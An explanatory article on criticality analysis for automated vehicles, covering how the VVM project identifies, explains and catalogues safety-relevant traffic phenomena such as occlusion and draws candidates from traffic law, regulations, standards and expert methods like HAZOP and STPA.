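# Criticality analysis for automated vehicles: identifying, cataloguing and updating safety-relevant traffic phenomena

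## What criticality analysis is and why it works with a list of phenomena

Criticality analysis is a method for identifying which factors in road traffic are associated with danger and why. Engineers carry it out before they design an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. Its main product is a catalogue of criticality phenomena, which are factors such as a slippery road, a pedestrian on the carriageway, or one road user being hidden from another (occlusion). The German research project VVM (Verification and Validation Methods) developed the method between 2019 and 2023 for driverless cars in cities. Most of these cars would be at Level 4 on the SAE automation scale, meaning they need no human fallback within their permitted conditions. Developers can use the catalogue when they analyse hazards, choose test scenarios and write the safety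 case, the structured argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road.

### Why distance driven is not enough

Showing that an ADS is safe by driving it and counting accidents would require an impractical distance, because serious accidents are rare per kilometre. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) estimates that human drivers in urban Germany have about 0.4 fatal car accidents involving occlusion per billion kilometres. If accidents occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of driving a distance *d* without one is e^(−*rd*), which falls to 5% when *d* is about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that an ADS does no worse than human drivers, test cars would have to cover about 7.5 billion kilometres without such an accident. A hundred cars averaging 50 km/h day and night would need about 170 years, and any software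 change in that time would put the earlier results in doubt. Pooling all fatal accidents shortens the distance, but the pooled figure does not show how the system handles occlusion.

Variety is a problem as well as rarity. Damm and Galbas (2018), in *Exploiting Learning and Scenario-based Specification Languages for the Verification and Validation*, argue that field tests cannot cover enough kilometres because the surroundings vary so much and make perception and trajectory planning so complex. Driving a fleet a very long way on dry roads reveals almost nothing about how it handles ice. Damm and Galbas propose scenario-based validation, which replaces much of the driving with a catalogue of scenarios. Testers expose the vehicle to each scenario, largely in virtual environments, and check its reaction.

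ISO 34501, the vocabulary standard in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, and a scene as a snapshot of everything present and how those things are related. Its example is a pedestrian who starts to cross the street while a car approaches. The car should slow to a stop and wait until the pedestrian has reached the other side.

But a list of scenarios drawn up directly for the catalogue would be arbitrary or endless. Speeds, distances and positions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible scenarios. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) also describes urban traffic as an open context, where new kinds of road users and new behaviour can appear without notice.

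People learn to drive without memorising situations. *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Koopmann, Neurohr et al., 2022) compares criticality analysis with a driving lesson. The instructor names a general danger (a wet road), explains it (the tyres grip less, so the car is harder to control) and gives a rule (drive more slowly). The method aims to write down the same kind of knowledge for an automated driving system. It uses a list of phenomena because one entry, such as occlusion, covers many scenarios, regardless of street or speed.

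### Criticality and criticality phenomena

Neurohr and colleagues define the criticality of a traffic situation as "the combined risk of the involved actors when the traffic situation is continued". The risk is that of everyone involved, and so includes the pedestrian and the cyclist as well as the people in the automated car. Several qualifications go with the definition:

- To determine criticality, the analyst takes into account the probabilities and types of harm, how the actors move and behave, and what restricts their actions.
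- The time horizon reaches only as far as the actors' intentions. For a pedestrian crossing the street, it ends at the far kerb.
- Criticality is higher when the actors have fewer actions, or sequences of actions, left with which to avoid harm.
- To get from a situation to a scenario, the analyst aggregates over time with a suitable function, for instance by taking the highest value.

The same factor, such as a pedestrian in the road, can involve very different criticality depending on how far away it is. At 60 metres, the driver of a car travelling at 50 km/h can brake gently, brake hard or steer around the pedestrian. Full braking takes about 12 metres on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of about 0.8, so at 15 metres the driver can do little except brake at once or swerve.

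Rain can reduce the road's friction. Koopmann and colleagues treat friction as reduced when the coefficient is 0.4 or less. At 0.4, the braking distance doubles to about 25 metres, so the car can no longer stop within 15 metres. Occlusion instead delays braking. If a parked van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, the driver could physically have braked earlier but had no visible reason to.

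*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines criticality by the options that remain, so one test case is more critical than another when fewer driving policies handle it safely. This is close to the third qualification above, although the VVM definition also takes into account the type of harm.

A criticality phenomenon is "a concrete influencing factor in a scenario", or a combination of such factors, associated with increased criticality. It need not make every scenario critical. Occlusion qualifies if situations with a hidden road user tend to be more critical than others, even though most drives past a parked van end without incident. Likewise, a pedestrian in the road can qualify despite being in little danger when all the cars are waiting at a red light. Neurohr and colleagues therefore speak of classes of danger.

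Rain is a less certain case. It lowers friction and visibility, but drivers may slow down enough to partly compensate, and light rain would then be only weakly associated with criticality. Heavy rain, or reduced friction itself, might be a better candidate. Whether a factor counts as a phenomenon therefore depends on the data, and can also depend on how narrowly the analyst defines the factor.

Phenomena can also indicate danger earlier than criticality metrics, which are formulas, such as time to collision, that quantify criticality. Metrics indicate danger only when a conflict is already close. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a kindergarten at pick-up time, when children are likely to be near the road and some may behave unpredictably. The kindergarten can be noticed long before a car has to brake hard.

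### Hazards, triggering conditions, edge cases and scenarios

Related terms are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses them inconsistently. Damm and Galbas wrote "hazards" for what VVM later named criticality phenomena, and their examples include an icy road and too small a lateral distance. In ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, hazard analysis covers what the vehicle itself may do wrong, such as failing to brake. Occlusion would then be a circumstance in which a failure to brake is more likely to hurt someone, rather than a hazard itself.

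A triggering condition, a term from ISO 21448, sets off a hazardous reaction in a particular system. Low sun that overexposes a camera is a triggering condition for an ADS that relies on that camera, but perhaps not for one that relies on lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Criticality phenomena belong to the traffic in an operational domain, such as urban roads in Germany, and can be described before a particular system is chosen. The two concepts overlap. VVM's analysts look separately for phenomena that matter in human traffic and for those that become relevant once a vehicle depends on sensors, and many of the latter will also be triggering conditions.

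The concept closest to a criticality phenomenon is the risk factor in ISO 34502 (*Road vehicles*, 2022), the ISO standard on safety evaluation. A risk factor raises the probability or severity of harm. This is a causal claim, so it is stronger than the association that a criticality phenomenon requires.

*Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021) describes edge cases as combinations of phenomena. *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* (Schoenawa and Neurohr) describes a fatal accident with 16 phenomena present at once, including night, rain, tram rails, dark clothing and a road user running a red light. None of these is unusual by itself. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) lists combining "triggering conditions or criticality phenomena" as one way to construct edge cases. Combining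 phenomena lets a short list describe many unusual situations, but it also brings back some of the original problem, because a hundred phenomena make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, far more than anyone would want to test one by one.

A scenario, finally, is the course of events in which phenomena occur. Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, for which ASAM's *Terms and definitions*, from a standards association for automotive development and testing, has these meanings (the examples are added):

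- Functional: a description in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van".
- Abstract: a formal description that a program can process and that captures the intent of the scenario, such as the relations "van hides pedestrian from car" and "pedestrian enters lane".
- Logical: a description with ranges of values, for example a car speed between 30 and 50 km/h.
- Concrete: a description in which every value is fixed at every moment, so that a simulator can run it.

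### The loop and its three branches

Neurohr and colleagues divide the procedure into a method branch, an information branch and a scenario branch. The method branch guides the work, as the analyst examines one phenomenon after another. The information branch supplies the information basis, which consists of knowledge (guidelines, expert surveys, literature, laws of nature) and data (from real traffic, proving grounds and simulation). It also contains an ontology, a formal vocabulary that keeps the meaning of terms consistent across these sources. In the scenario branch, the analyst builds classes of scenarios and individual instances of them whenever a measurement or experiment in the method branch requires them.

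For occlusion, one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. Identify the candidate and formalise it. An expert names occlusion, or it turns up in accident records, and the analyst words it so precisely that a program can recognise it in data.
2. Estimate the association. Using a criticality metric and a threshold, the analyst checks whether occlusion goes with higher criticality. If the association is too weak, the analyst makes the candidate more general, refines it (to a pedestrian behind a parked van, say) or discards it.
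3. Look for an existing explanation. If the catalogue already explains occlusion in general, a new entry for hidden cyclists can reuse that work or skip the causal analysis altogether.
4. Explain the phenomenon causally. The analyst draws a causal relation, a graph of how occlusion arises and how it raises criticality in a given context, and improves it until it explains enough of the evidence.
5. Catalogue the phenomenon with its graph and evidence, and go to the next one.

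The analyst looks for association before cause because association is easier to establish and a causal model of every candidate would take too much work. Association can also mislead, so Koopmann and colleagues let the analyst drop a phenomenon at the causal stage if its effect on criticality turns out to be too small. They also extend the loop to safety principles. As an illustration, they use the causal relation for reduced friction to derive the rule that an ADS should not operate when at least 10 millimetres of precipitation fall per hour at or below 0 °C.

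The loop is complete as designed, but VVM carried out some parts much more fully than others. In their 2023 review, Neurohr and colleagues consider the identification and formalisation of phenomena far advanced, but report that the project had estimated associations, tested causal relations and processed abstract scenarios for only a few examples.

### The two working assumptions

The loop leads to a usable catalogue only if traffic has a certain structure. Neurohr and colleagues state this as two assumptions:

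- (A1) Only a limited number of phenomena are relevant, few enough for analysts to manage.
- (A2) As the information basis grows, each relevant phenomenon leaves traces in it.

If A1 fails, the list never ends. If A2 fails, it may end while something dangerous is still missing from it.

Damm and Galbas support A1 by reasoning that people could not drive at all if the space of traffic situations had no underlying structure. Galbas (2020) goes further in *Next development step for safety assessment of L4/5 vehicles within PEGASUS-Family*, arguing that because humans drive safely, there are only finitely many phenomena, and that people transfer the patterns they have learned to new situations. This reasoning makes A1 plausible but doesn't prove it. People may rely on a modest number of patterns that nobody can fully write down, and an automated vehicle that uses cameras and radar will have weaknesses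 that no human driver shares.

A2 is the assumption that a phenomenon that matters should sooner or later show up in accidents, recordings or expert knowledge. In his 2021 talk, Neurohr connected this assumption with the completeness of the catalogue. By November 2023, in a talk with the same title as the review, *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems*, Neurohr (2023) had replaced "completeness" with "saturation", the more cautious claim that new information stops yielding new phenomena. The review presents evidence for both assumptions, described there as non-conclusive, and only for automated passenger cars with cameras, radar and lidar in German cities.

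### Origin and uptake

The idea goes back to a 2018 paper by Damm, of the Oldenburg research institute OFFIS, and Galbas, of the supplier Bosch. They wanted learning algorithms to extract the dangerous factors from traffic databases, with a stated level of confidence that none in the data had been missed. They started from PEGASUS, a publicly funded German project on automated highway driving that had 17 partners and began in 2016. Two successor projects turned to city traffic in 2019. SET Level dealt with simulation. VVM, which had 23 partners and a budget of 47 million euros, dealt with methods for showing that a vehicle is safe.

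Criticality analysis took its present form in VVM. The concept paper, *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021), laid out a process that combines expert knowledge with data and takes place before any particular vehicle is designed. The 2023 review left both definitions unchanged but separated the search for associations from the causal analysis.

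ISO 34502, an international standard published in November 2022, includes an Annex E on deriving and structuring scenarios by criticality analysis. The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the standard without using it. The standard also applies only to limited-access highways, while VVM developed the method for city streets. The standard's main text uses a different approach, in which engineers combine risk factors from perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) traces this approach to a joint effort of Japanese manufacturers. ASAM's scenario language OpenSCENARIO 2.0 refers to the concept paper for its notion of abstract scenarios.

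Uptake outside these circles is harder to judge. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) and *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) all cite the concept paper. Researchers evidently know the method, but citations are weak evidence that anyone has run the loop. The worked examples in the 2023 review come largely from VVM's own partners.

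## Collecting candidates from traffic law, standards and official scenario lists

The loop begins with identifying candidates, and the easiest sources are texts that authorities have published. Many traffic rules exist because people were repeatedly hurt in a certain situation, so the analyst can infer a phenomenon from a rule that doesn't mention it. Regulations and standards for automated vehicles are more direct sources, because many contain lists of scenarios. But these texts were not written as catalogues of phenomena, so the analyst has to extract the candidates.

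### From one rule to several candidates

Section 26 of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) governs zebra crossings. When people on foot or in wheelchairs recognisably want to cross, drivers must approach at moderate speed, let them cross and wait if necessary. Drivers may not overtake at the crossing, or drive onto it in stalled traffic if they would have to stop there. A separate provision forbids stopping on the crossing or within five metres before it.

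For each part of the rule, the analyst can ask how road users break it, what makes it hard to follow, and what can still go wrong when everyone obeys:

- Drivers must recognise that someone wants to cross. This is difficult if a pedestrian stands at the kerb looking at a phone, or starts to cross and then turns back. Candidate: pedestrian with unclear intention.
- Drivers must also recognise the crossing, but snow or wear may have hidden the stripes. Candidate: crossing markings not visible.
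- A driver illegally overtakes a car that has stopped for a pedestrian, and the stopped car blocks the view. Candidate: pedestrian occluded by a vehicle waiting at the crossing.
- A queue comes to a halt across the stripes, and people walk through the gaps. Candidate: pedestrian emerging between stationary vehicles.
- The rule gives no priority to cyclists who ride across, and they arrive faster than pedestrians. Candidate: cyclist riding over a pedestrian crossing.
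- A driver brakes for a pedestrian, as the rule requires, while another car follows too closely. Candidate: close follower behind a braking vehicle.

A candidate shouldn't depend on someone breaking the law. "Pedestrian occluded by a vehicle near a crossing" is better than "illegally parked vehicle", because a vehicle parked legally under the five-metre provision can still hide a pedestrian for too long. Suppose a van two metres wide stands at the kerb, exactly five metres before the crossing. A driver passing it sits about 3.8 metres from the kerb. By similar triangles, this driver can see a pedestrian waiting at the kerb only from 5 × 3.8 / 2 = 9.5 metres before the crossing. That is less than the 12-metre braking distance from 50 km/h on dry asphalt, even without any reaction time.

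Another driver's failure to yield can be a candidate because it is a factor in the traffic around the automated car. If the automated car itself fails to yield, its developers have missed a requirement. At this stage a candidate needs only a plausible link to danger and a reference to the section and version of the rule it came from.

General rules can yield more candidates than specific ones. In *What is the contribution of lists of functional scenarios* (2024), DGITM, the directorate for infrastructure, transport and mobility in the French transport ministry, distinguishes "binary" requirements, such as stopping at a stop sign, from "fuzzy" ones, such as merging from a road without priority. It expects the fuzzy ones to yield more. One of its examples is the duty to adapt speed to the circumstances, which it applies to anything that makes movement unpredictable or reduces the driver's margin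 for manoeuvre. It names ten such circumstances, including dense traffic, a damaged road surface, bad weather and parked vehicles that obstruct the view. Fewer options mean higher criticality, so most of the ten can go directly onto the list of candidates.

However, traffic codes leave out whatever people manage without instruction, because legislators wrote them for people. For example, no code tells drivers to ignore a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, but a camera-based system might brake for it.

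### Type-approval rules

Type-approval rules set out what a manufacturer must show before it can sell a vehicle. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, has separate annexes for critical scenarios, track tests and tests on open roads. In DGITM's summary, the parameters include road friction, the visibility of lane markings, lighting, and how hard the vehicle ahead brakes or how fast it moves sideways. One scenario is the cut-out, a motorway example of occlusion in which the vehicle ahead swerves out of the lane and reveals a stationary one. The regulation's pedestrian requirement concerns an unobstructed pedestrian, so an analyst working only from that clause would miss occlusion.

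EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, including those in cities. The regulation's minimum set contains about ten scenarios, by DGITM's count, and combines common manoeuvres, such as turning and crossing, with typical other road users. Manufacturers have to generate further scenarios from accident data, driving experience, expert opinion and risk analysis, and incident reports add more after approval. According to the recitals, tests alone are not enough for such complex systems. Manufacturers must also document that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios".

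The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, objected that the tests in the draft dealt mainly with other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns. An analyst who relied on those tests for criticality analysis would inherit the same bias. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, among other things adding specifications for automated valet parking.

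The newest text is UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. A UN forum approved it in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies the rules accepts vehicles from the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement. Under that agreement, each party starts its own process for adopting the rules and can decline them by giving written reasons, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

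DGITM's *Expected contribution of scenarios for safety validation* (2022) reported that a UN working group planned a scenario catalogue adaptable to public roads worldwide. By March 2026, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the drafts relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, so an analyst will not find a long list of fixed tests in the new regulation. However, a table in the draft's Annex 5 describes how pedestrians, cyclists and animals behave, and these behaviours are already close to phenomena.

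Assessors still run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026) says that the test scenarios depend on the automated feature, its operational design domain and the manufacturer's safety case. This makes the manufacturer's own catalogue more important, because an assessor who selects tests from a safety case that omits occlusion may miss it too.

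Discussion of the regulation also showed that traffic law assumes road users know the rules. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would name children and animals as safety-relevant objects, because nobody can expect them to respond predictably to vehicle signals or traffic rules. In a related debate on whether animals count as road users, some experts asked whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. Analysts must likewise decide how much a broad legal term covers whenever they turn one into a candidate.

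### Standards, the Japanese framework and consumer tests

The safety evaluation framework of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association (JAMA) is organised more systematically than most of the regulations. It divides driving into perception, decision and control, and assigns a type of disturbance to each. Perception disturbances include blind spots and conditions that impair a sensor. Traffic disturbances are movements of other road users that the vehicle must react to. Vehicle disturbances, such as crosswind or a slippery surface, affect whether the vehicle moves as intended.

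For motorways, the framework combines three road sections (main carriageway, merging area and exit), two manoeuvres of the automated car (keeping or changing lane) and four movements of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, accelerating and braking). This makes 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 traffic patterns. Because the structure is explicit, an analyst can see which combinations it contains and which road users it leaves out, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

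ISO 34502 uses the same three types of disturbance. DGITM describes the related Japanese research project SAKURA, which aims to catalogue all critical scenarios that vehicles could meet in practice. SAKURA is also building a database to quantify what is reasonably foreseeable, for example how abruptly another vehicle might cut in.

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise because a function is insufficient for the situation, even though nothing has malfunctioned. Its annexes give examples of scenario factors, such as weather, time of day and road condition. Entries such as fog need hardly any extraction, unlike the patterns above, but they are still only candidates.

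Consumer organisations publish test protocols too. In one Euro NCAP test, a child dummy runs into the road from behind parked cars. The protocol specifies the dummy's speed and the position of the parked cars, so engineers can repeat the test exactly. However, Euro NCAP designed the test to rate emergency braking in ordinary cars, and a protocol for comparing products on a test track can include only a few cases.

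| Source | Example entry | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic code | No stopping within five metres before a zebra crossing | Pedestrian occluded by a stationary vehicle |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary one | Cut-out; obstacle in lane; occlusion by a moving vehicle |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Turning at a junction | Crossing paths; road user with priority |
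| UN Regulation No. 185 | Behaviour of animals | Animal on the carriageway |
| ISO 34502 and JAMA | Another vehicle cuts in | Cut-in; short distance after a lane change |
| ISO 21448 | Fog | Reduced visibility |
| Euro NCAP | Child runs out from behind parked cars | Occluded pedestrian; running child |

### The French list of functional scenarios

DGITM produced a much longer list. On 5 September 2024 it brought together officials from the transport and interior ministries, the vehicle testing company UTAC and the research institute SystemX. They started from earlier French documents and foreign lists, and wrote scenarios in ordinary language for seven predefined families. The published result has 218 entries:

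- manoeuvres that driving examiners assess most often (33)
- situations common in accident data (30)
- conflicts at intersections (32)
- encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users elsewhere (42)
- secondary accidents involving a third road user (30)
- scenes that call for caution without an immediate risk of collision (30)
- courtesy and anticipation, such as waiting for a bus to pull out (21)

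According to DGITM, the participants went beyond the existing lists. The last two families are examples of this. A scheme that combines the movements of two vehicles is unlikely to produce "Approaching a group with flags", where the flags block part of the view.

DGITM also acknowledges weaknesses in the list. Duplicates remain, and some entries describe what the automated car should do instead of what happens to it. "Presence of dense traffic" is a phenomenon with no course of events. Another entry has the car slow down at a puddle to avoid splashing pedestrians, a situation that involves little danger.

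DGITM's review of other countries includes the United States, where NHTSA published about 50 functional scenarios in 2018, based on a 2007 analysis of situations before accidents. Such a basis is traceable but becomes outdated. For example, accidents with shared electric scooters became common only about a decade after the analysis. The French list does include motorised personal mobility devices. Singapore published a list in 2020, and Britain has a national scenario database run by the University of Warwick. In Germany, DGITM found "no clearly identified scenario selection approach", although it names VVM and PEGASUS. This is consistent with a project that collected phenomena rather than aiming for a fixed set of scenarios.

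DGITM is wary of finite lists, including its own, which has no regulatory force. A regulator that treated safe responses to a fixed list as proof of safety would take over the manufacturer's responsibility for choosing the right scenarios. It is also hard to document that a list based on expert opinion represents traffic well. DGITM therefore proposes using such lists to detect omissions. If a listed scenario can occur where the system is meant to drive and the manufacturer has not considered it, the authority has reason to suspect that other foreseeable scenarios are missing too. Analysts can check a catalogue of phenomena in the same way, although finding every listed item in it would be weak evidence that it is complete.

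### Splitting a scenario into phenomena

In *Evidenzorientierte Ableitung von sicherheitsrelevanten Grundszenarien für die Fahrdomäne Bundesautobahn* (2022), a study for the German Federal Highway Research Institute, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues show how to separate scenarios from phenomena. They describe motorway driving with base scenarios, such as following another vehicle, and add ten "complicating factors", including traction, curves, restricted visibility and a preceding accident. They took the factors from regulations, existing classifications and expert knowledge. A complicating factor can only supplement a scenario because it cannot cause one on its own.

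Criticality phenomena are a broader category and can include a vehicle cutting in, which Weber and colleagues treat as part of the scenario. They also leave out intentions and norms as far as possible, because measured driving data usually do not reveal them. An analyst who starts from traffic law can add some of that content, such as a driver ignoring someone else's right of way.

One entry in the French list is a child, hidden by other vehicles, who runs after a ball into the road. An analyst could split it as follows:

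1. Leave out how the automated car should react, because that belongs to the requirements.
2. Write down each actor, object, condition and relation: a child, a ball, vehicles that hide the child, and the child running into the road.
3. Remove or replace one element at a time and ask whether the danger would fall. Without the vehicles, a driver would see the child earlier. An adult would be more likely to check for traffic. A walking child would leave more time to brake.
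4. Compare the remaining elements with the candidates already collected, merge duplicates, and keep a reference to the original scenario.

This yields three candidates: occluded pedestrian, child near the road, and pedestrian running into the road. The ball's effect is less clear, because it explains why the child runs but may also warn the driver as it rolls into the road. Removing it could make the situation safer or more dangerous, so the analyst can keep it as a separate candidate until data show its effect.

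Splitting the scenario into three separate candidates removes the information that the child was hidden first and then ran out, and that the combination may be much more dangerous than each factor alone. The reference to the original scenario is therefore worth keeping. Splitting also involves judgement, and a second analyst might well record "road user who does not follow the rules" where the first wrote "child".

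Splitting the entries shortens the list. At least 20 of the 218 French entries involve a road user or object that somebody cannot see. Two of them, both in the family on vulnerable road users, describe almost the same case, a pedestrian behind a stationary vehicle or vegetation. Once split, these entries share one general candidate, occlusion, with a few special cases for what blocks the view: a parked vehicle, a moving vehicle, vegetation, or another pedestrian. DGITM's *Generation, feeding and enrichment of scenarios* (2022) had already moved in this direction by treating "masks", its word for whatever blocks the view, as a separate concept that engineers can combine with many scenarios.

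## Collecting candidates from domain experts

Traffic codes and official scenario lists leave out much of what accident researchers, driving instructors and sensor engineers know from their work. Neurohr and colleagues list guided brainstorming, videos of critical scenes and driving-school catalogues as ways to collect this knowledge, in addition to accident databases. Analysts can also adapt HAZOP and STPA, two stricter techniques that safety engineers use in other industries, to road traffic.

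### Brainstorming along the six layers

In a guided session, a facilitator takes the group through the traffic scene part by part. If the facilitator only asks what makes traffic dangerous, the answers tend to cluster around whatever someone mentions first. The six-layer model already divides the scene into parts. The PEGASUS project used it for motorways, and Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) extended it to cities in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They compare the first three layers to the board of a board game, the fourth to the pieces, and the last two to something that hovers above the board and influences everything on it.

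| Layer | Contents | Example phenomenon | Special case of occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Road network and traffic guidance | Roads, markings, signs, traffic lights | Degraded lane markings | Crest in the road hides an oncoming car |
| 2. Roadside structures | Buildings, vegetation, guardrails | Building close to a junction | Hedge hides a cyclist on a side road |
| 3. Temporary changes to layers 1 and 2 | Roadworks signs, temporary markings, fallen trees | Contradictory markings at roadworks | Construction fence hides a pedestrian |
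| 4. Dynamic objects | Vehicles, people and animals, even when stationary | Dark clothing of a pedestrian | Parked van hides a child |
| 5. Environmental conditions | Weather, light, wet or icy road | Rain | Fog hides a stationary car |
| 6. Digital information | States of traffic lights, radio messages between vehicles | Traffic light out of order | Hidden car sends no message that it is about to turn |

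The VVM phenomena that Schoenawa and Neurohr name include degraded markings, dark clothing and rain. The other entries are illustrations. Nothing in layer 6 blocks a view, but a radio message can compensate when a view is blocked. For example, Scholtes and colleagues describe two cars approaching a junction, where one driver cannot see that the other is indicating left.

A session with, say, an accident researcher, a driving instructor, a sensor engineer and a traffic planner could run as follows:

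1. The facilitator states the operational domain, such as urban roads in Germany, and names a layer.
2. Each participant writes down candidates alone, so that the first speaker does not steer the others.
3. The participants read out their candidates and add to them. Nobody rejects anything yet.
4. A scribe records the wording, the layer, the suspected reason for the danger and who proposed it.
5. After the last layer, the group looks for combinations across layers and merges obvious duplicates.

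Working through the layers isn't enough, because some important phenomena belong to none of them. Scholtes and colleagues designed the model to describe what is physically present, regardless of who is looking. Occlusion appears in no layer because whether a van hides a child depends on where the observer is, although an analyst can calculate it from their positions. The friction coefficient is missing for a similar reason, since it depends on the tyres as well as the road. The model also excludes goals, values and norms, so working through it won't prompt experts to consider a pedestrian with unclear intentions.

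The facilitator therefore has to ask further questions for each layer, such as what in that layer could block a view, what the obstruction could hide, and from whom. Pairing each of the five layers that contain possible obstructions with four things they might hide (a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle or a traffic light) gives 20 special cases, and the experts can strike the implausible ones. Asking "from whom?" also shows that an obstruction can block both road users' views. For example, a child hidden from a driver by a van usually cannot see the car either.

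A group can also generate questions by combining the layers with driving tasks. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) crosses the PEGASUS layers with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. The group could likewise ask what in each layer makes a left turn harder, but six layers and 21 behaviours make 126 questions, more than most workshops can handle.

Groups can also lose time arguing about which layer a candidate belongs in. In the model, a tree at the roadside is in layer 2, a falling tree in layer 4 and a tree lying on the road in layer 3. The choice of layer hardly matters while the group is still collecting candidates, because the scribe can merge duplicate entries.

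### Guide words and control structures

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A small team of designers, operators and safety engineers describes what a function should do and then applies a fixed set of guide words to it. For the function "detect a pedestrian and brake", the team might write down:

- No: the car does not detect the pedestrian, because a van is in the way.
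- Late: the car detects the pedestrian only at the edge of the van.
- Part of: the car detects the head of a child behind a low wall, but not the body.
- Other than: the car mistakes a motionless pedestrian for a post.

A worksheet lists each deviation with its causes and consequences. Causes outside the vehicle, such as a van or a wall, become candidates. Because each row covers one deviation of one function, the team can easily miss combinations and anything unrelated to the functions it started from.

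STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from control instead. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, explain its premise that most accidents in software-intensive systems come from unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, for example a planner that commands the brakes and receives information from the cameras. For every command, they ask whether it could be unsafe in four ways:

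- The planner does not brake when it should.
- It brakes when braking is dangerous, for instance with another car close behind.
- It brakes too early or too late.
- It stops braking too soon or continues for too long.

The phrase "stops too soon" leads analysts to a form of occlusion that the six layers do not suggest. A pedestrian whom the car has already detected walks behind a waiting vehicle, and the planner releases the brakes because it treats the pedestrian as gone. The analysts can record "road user disappears from view while crossing" as a candidate.

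*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a study of lane-keeping assistance that used STPA to find hazardous control actions under various triggering conditions. In criticality analysis, however, no particular system exists yet, so analysts have to draw a generic control diagram. They will overlook dangers from parts or interactions that the diagram leaves out. STPA is also laborious, which is one reason engineers have started to use language models for parts of it.

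### Videos, driving schools, surveys and literature

Accident researchers can watch recordings of crashes and near-crashes and pause each one when an attentive driver might have noticed the danger. They note the time, what the driver could see and what was hidden. *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data*, a doctoral dissertation, examines nearly 3,000 such events to find those that might challenge an automated system. It concentrates on surprises, including cases with line-of-sight problems.

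Video is a more reliable record of events than memory, but a camera may not capture a thin layer of ice or the driver's intentions. Reviewers who know that a crash is coming may also read ordinary details as warning signs. Including clips that end harmlessly would help, because the same details may be just as common in them.

Driving instructors and exam writers have already recorded much of this experience. The official questions for the German theory test include a chapter on hazards, with topics such as darkness, weather and the behaviour of pedestrians. An analyst can copy each hazard with its explanation and recommended response. Like traffic codes, the material leaves out whatever people manage without instruction. It also includes fatigue and alcohol, which do not affect an ADS but remain candidates because they affect other drivers.

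Surveys reach people who would rarely attend an engineering workshop, such as bus drivers, police officers and cyclists. Respondents describe dangerous situations in their own words, and the analyst assigns the answers to candidate phenomena. An answer such as "bad visibility" could mean fog, a dirty windscreen or a parked van, and if the survey is anonymous, the analyst cannot ask the respondent which was meant.

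A literature review requires no participants. The analyst records each factor with its source and the traffic it applies to. The review will miss factors that researchers have not studied. Other factors may look better supported than they are because many publications repeat the same original finding.

### Perfect, idealised and real perception

No single group knows enough about both traffic and sensors to collect everything at once. Following a suggestion by Damm and Galbas, VVM's experts therefore began with the phenomena of human traffic and left the sensor-dependent ones for a second round. To structure this division, Neurohr and colleagues define three levels of perception:

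- Perfect perception is the error-free observation of all objects and properties relevant to the driving task. An icy road remains dangerous at this level, because even a car that knows everything about its surroundings may be unable to stop in time.
- Perception with perfect technology is error-free within the defined limits of an idealised sensor. A perfect camera has infinite resolution and a precisely bounded field of view, but it still can't see through a van. A perfect lidar or radar measures distances without error but does not show whether a traffic light is red.
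- Perception with real technology contains the errors of a particular product. Low sun overexposes a camera, pixels fail, or an algorithm misclassifies an object because similar ones were missing from its training data.

The definitions also cover algorithms. A perfect perception algorithm interprets sensor data without error in terms of a predefined ontology, provided the data are sufficient. Even such an algorithm would have trouble with a new kind of vehicle that the ontology has no term for.

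Each level requires a different method. Engineers can deduce the problems of an idealised camera from its stated limits before anyone builds it. With real sensors, they have to observe failures and generalise from them, and the results apply only to the implementation they examined.

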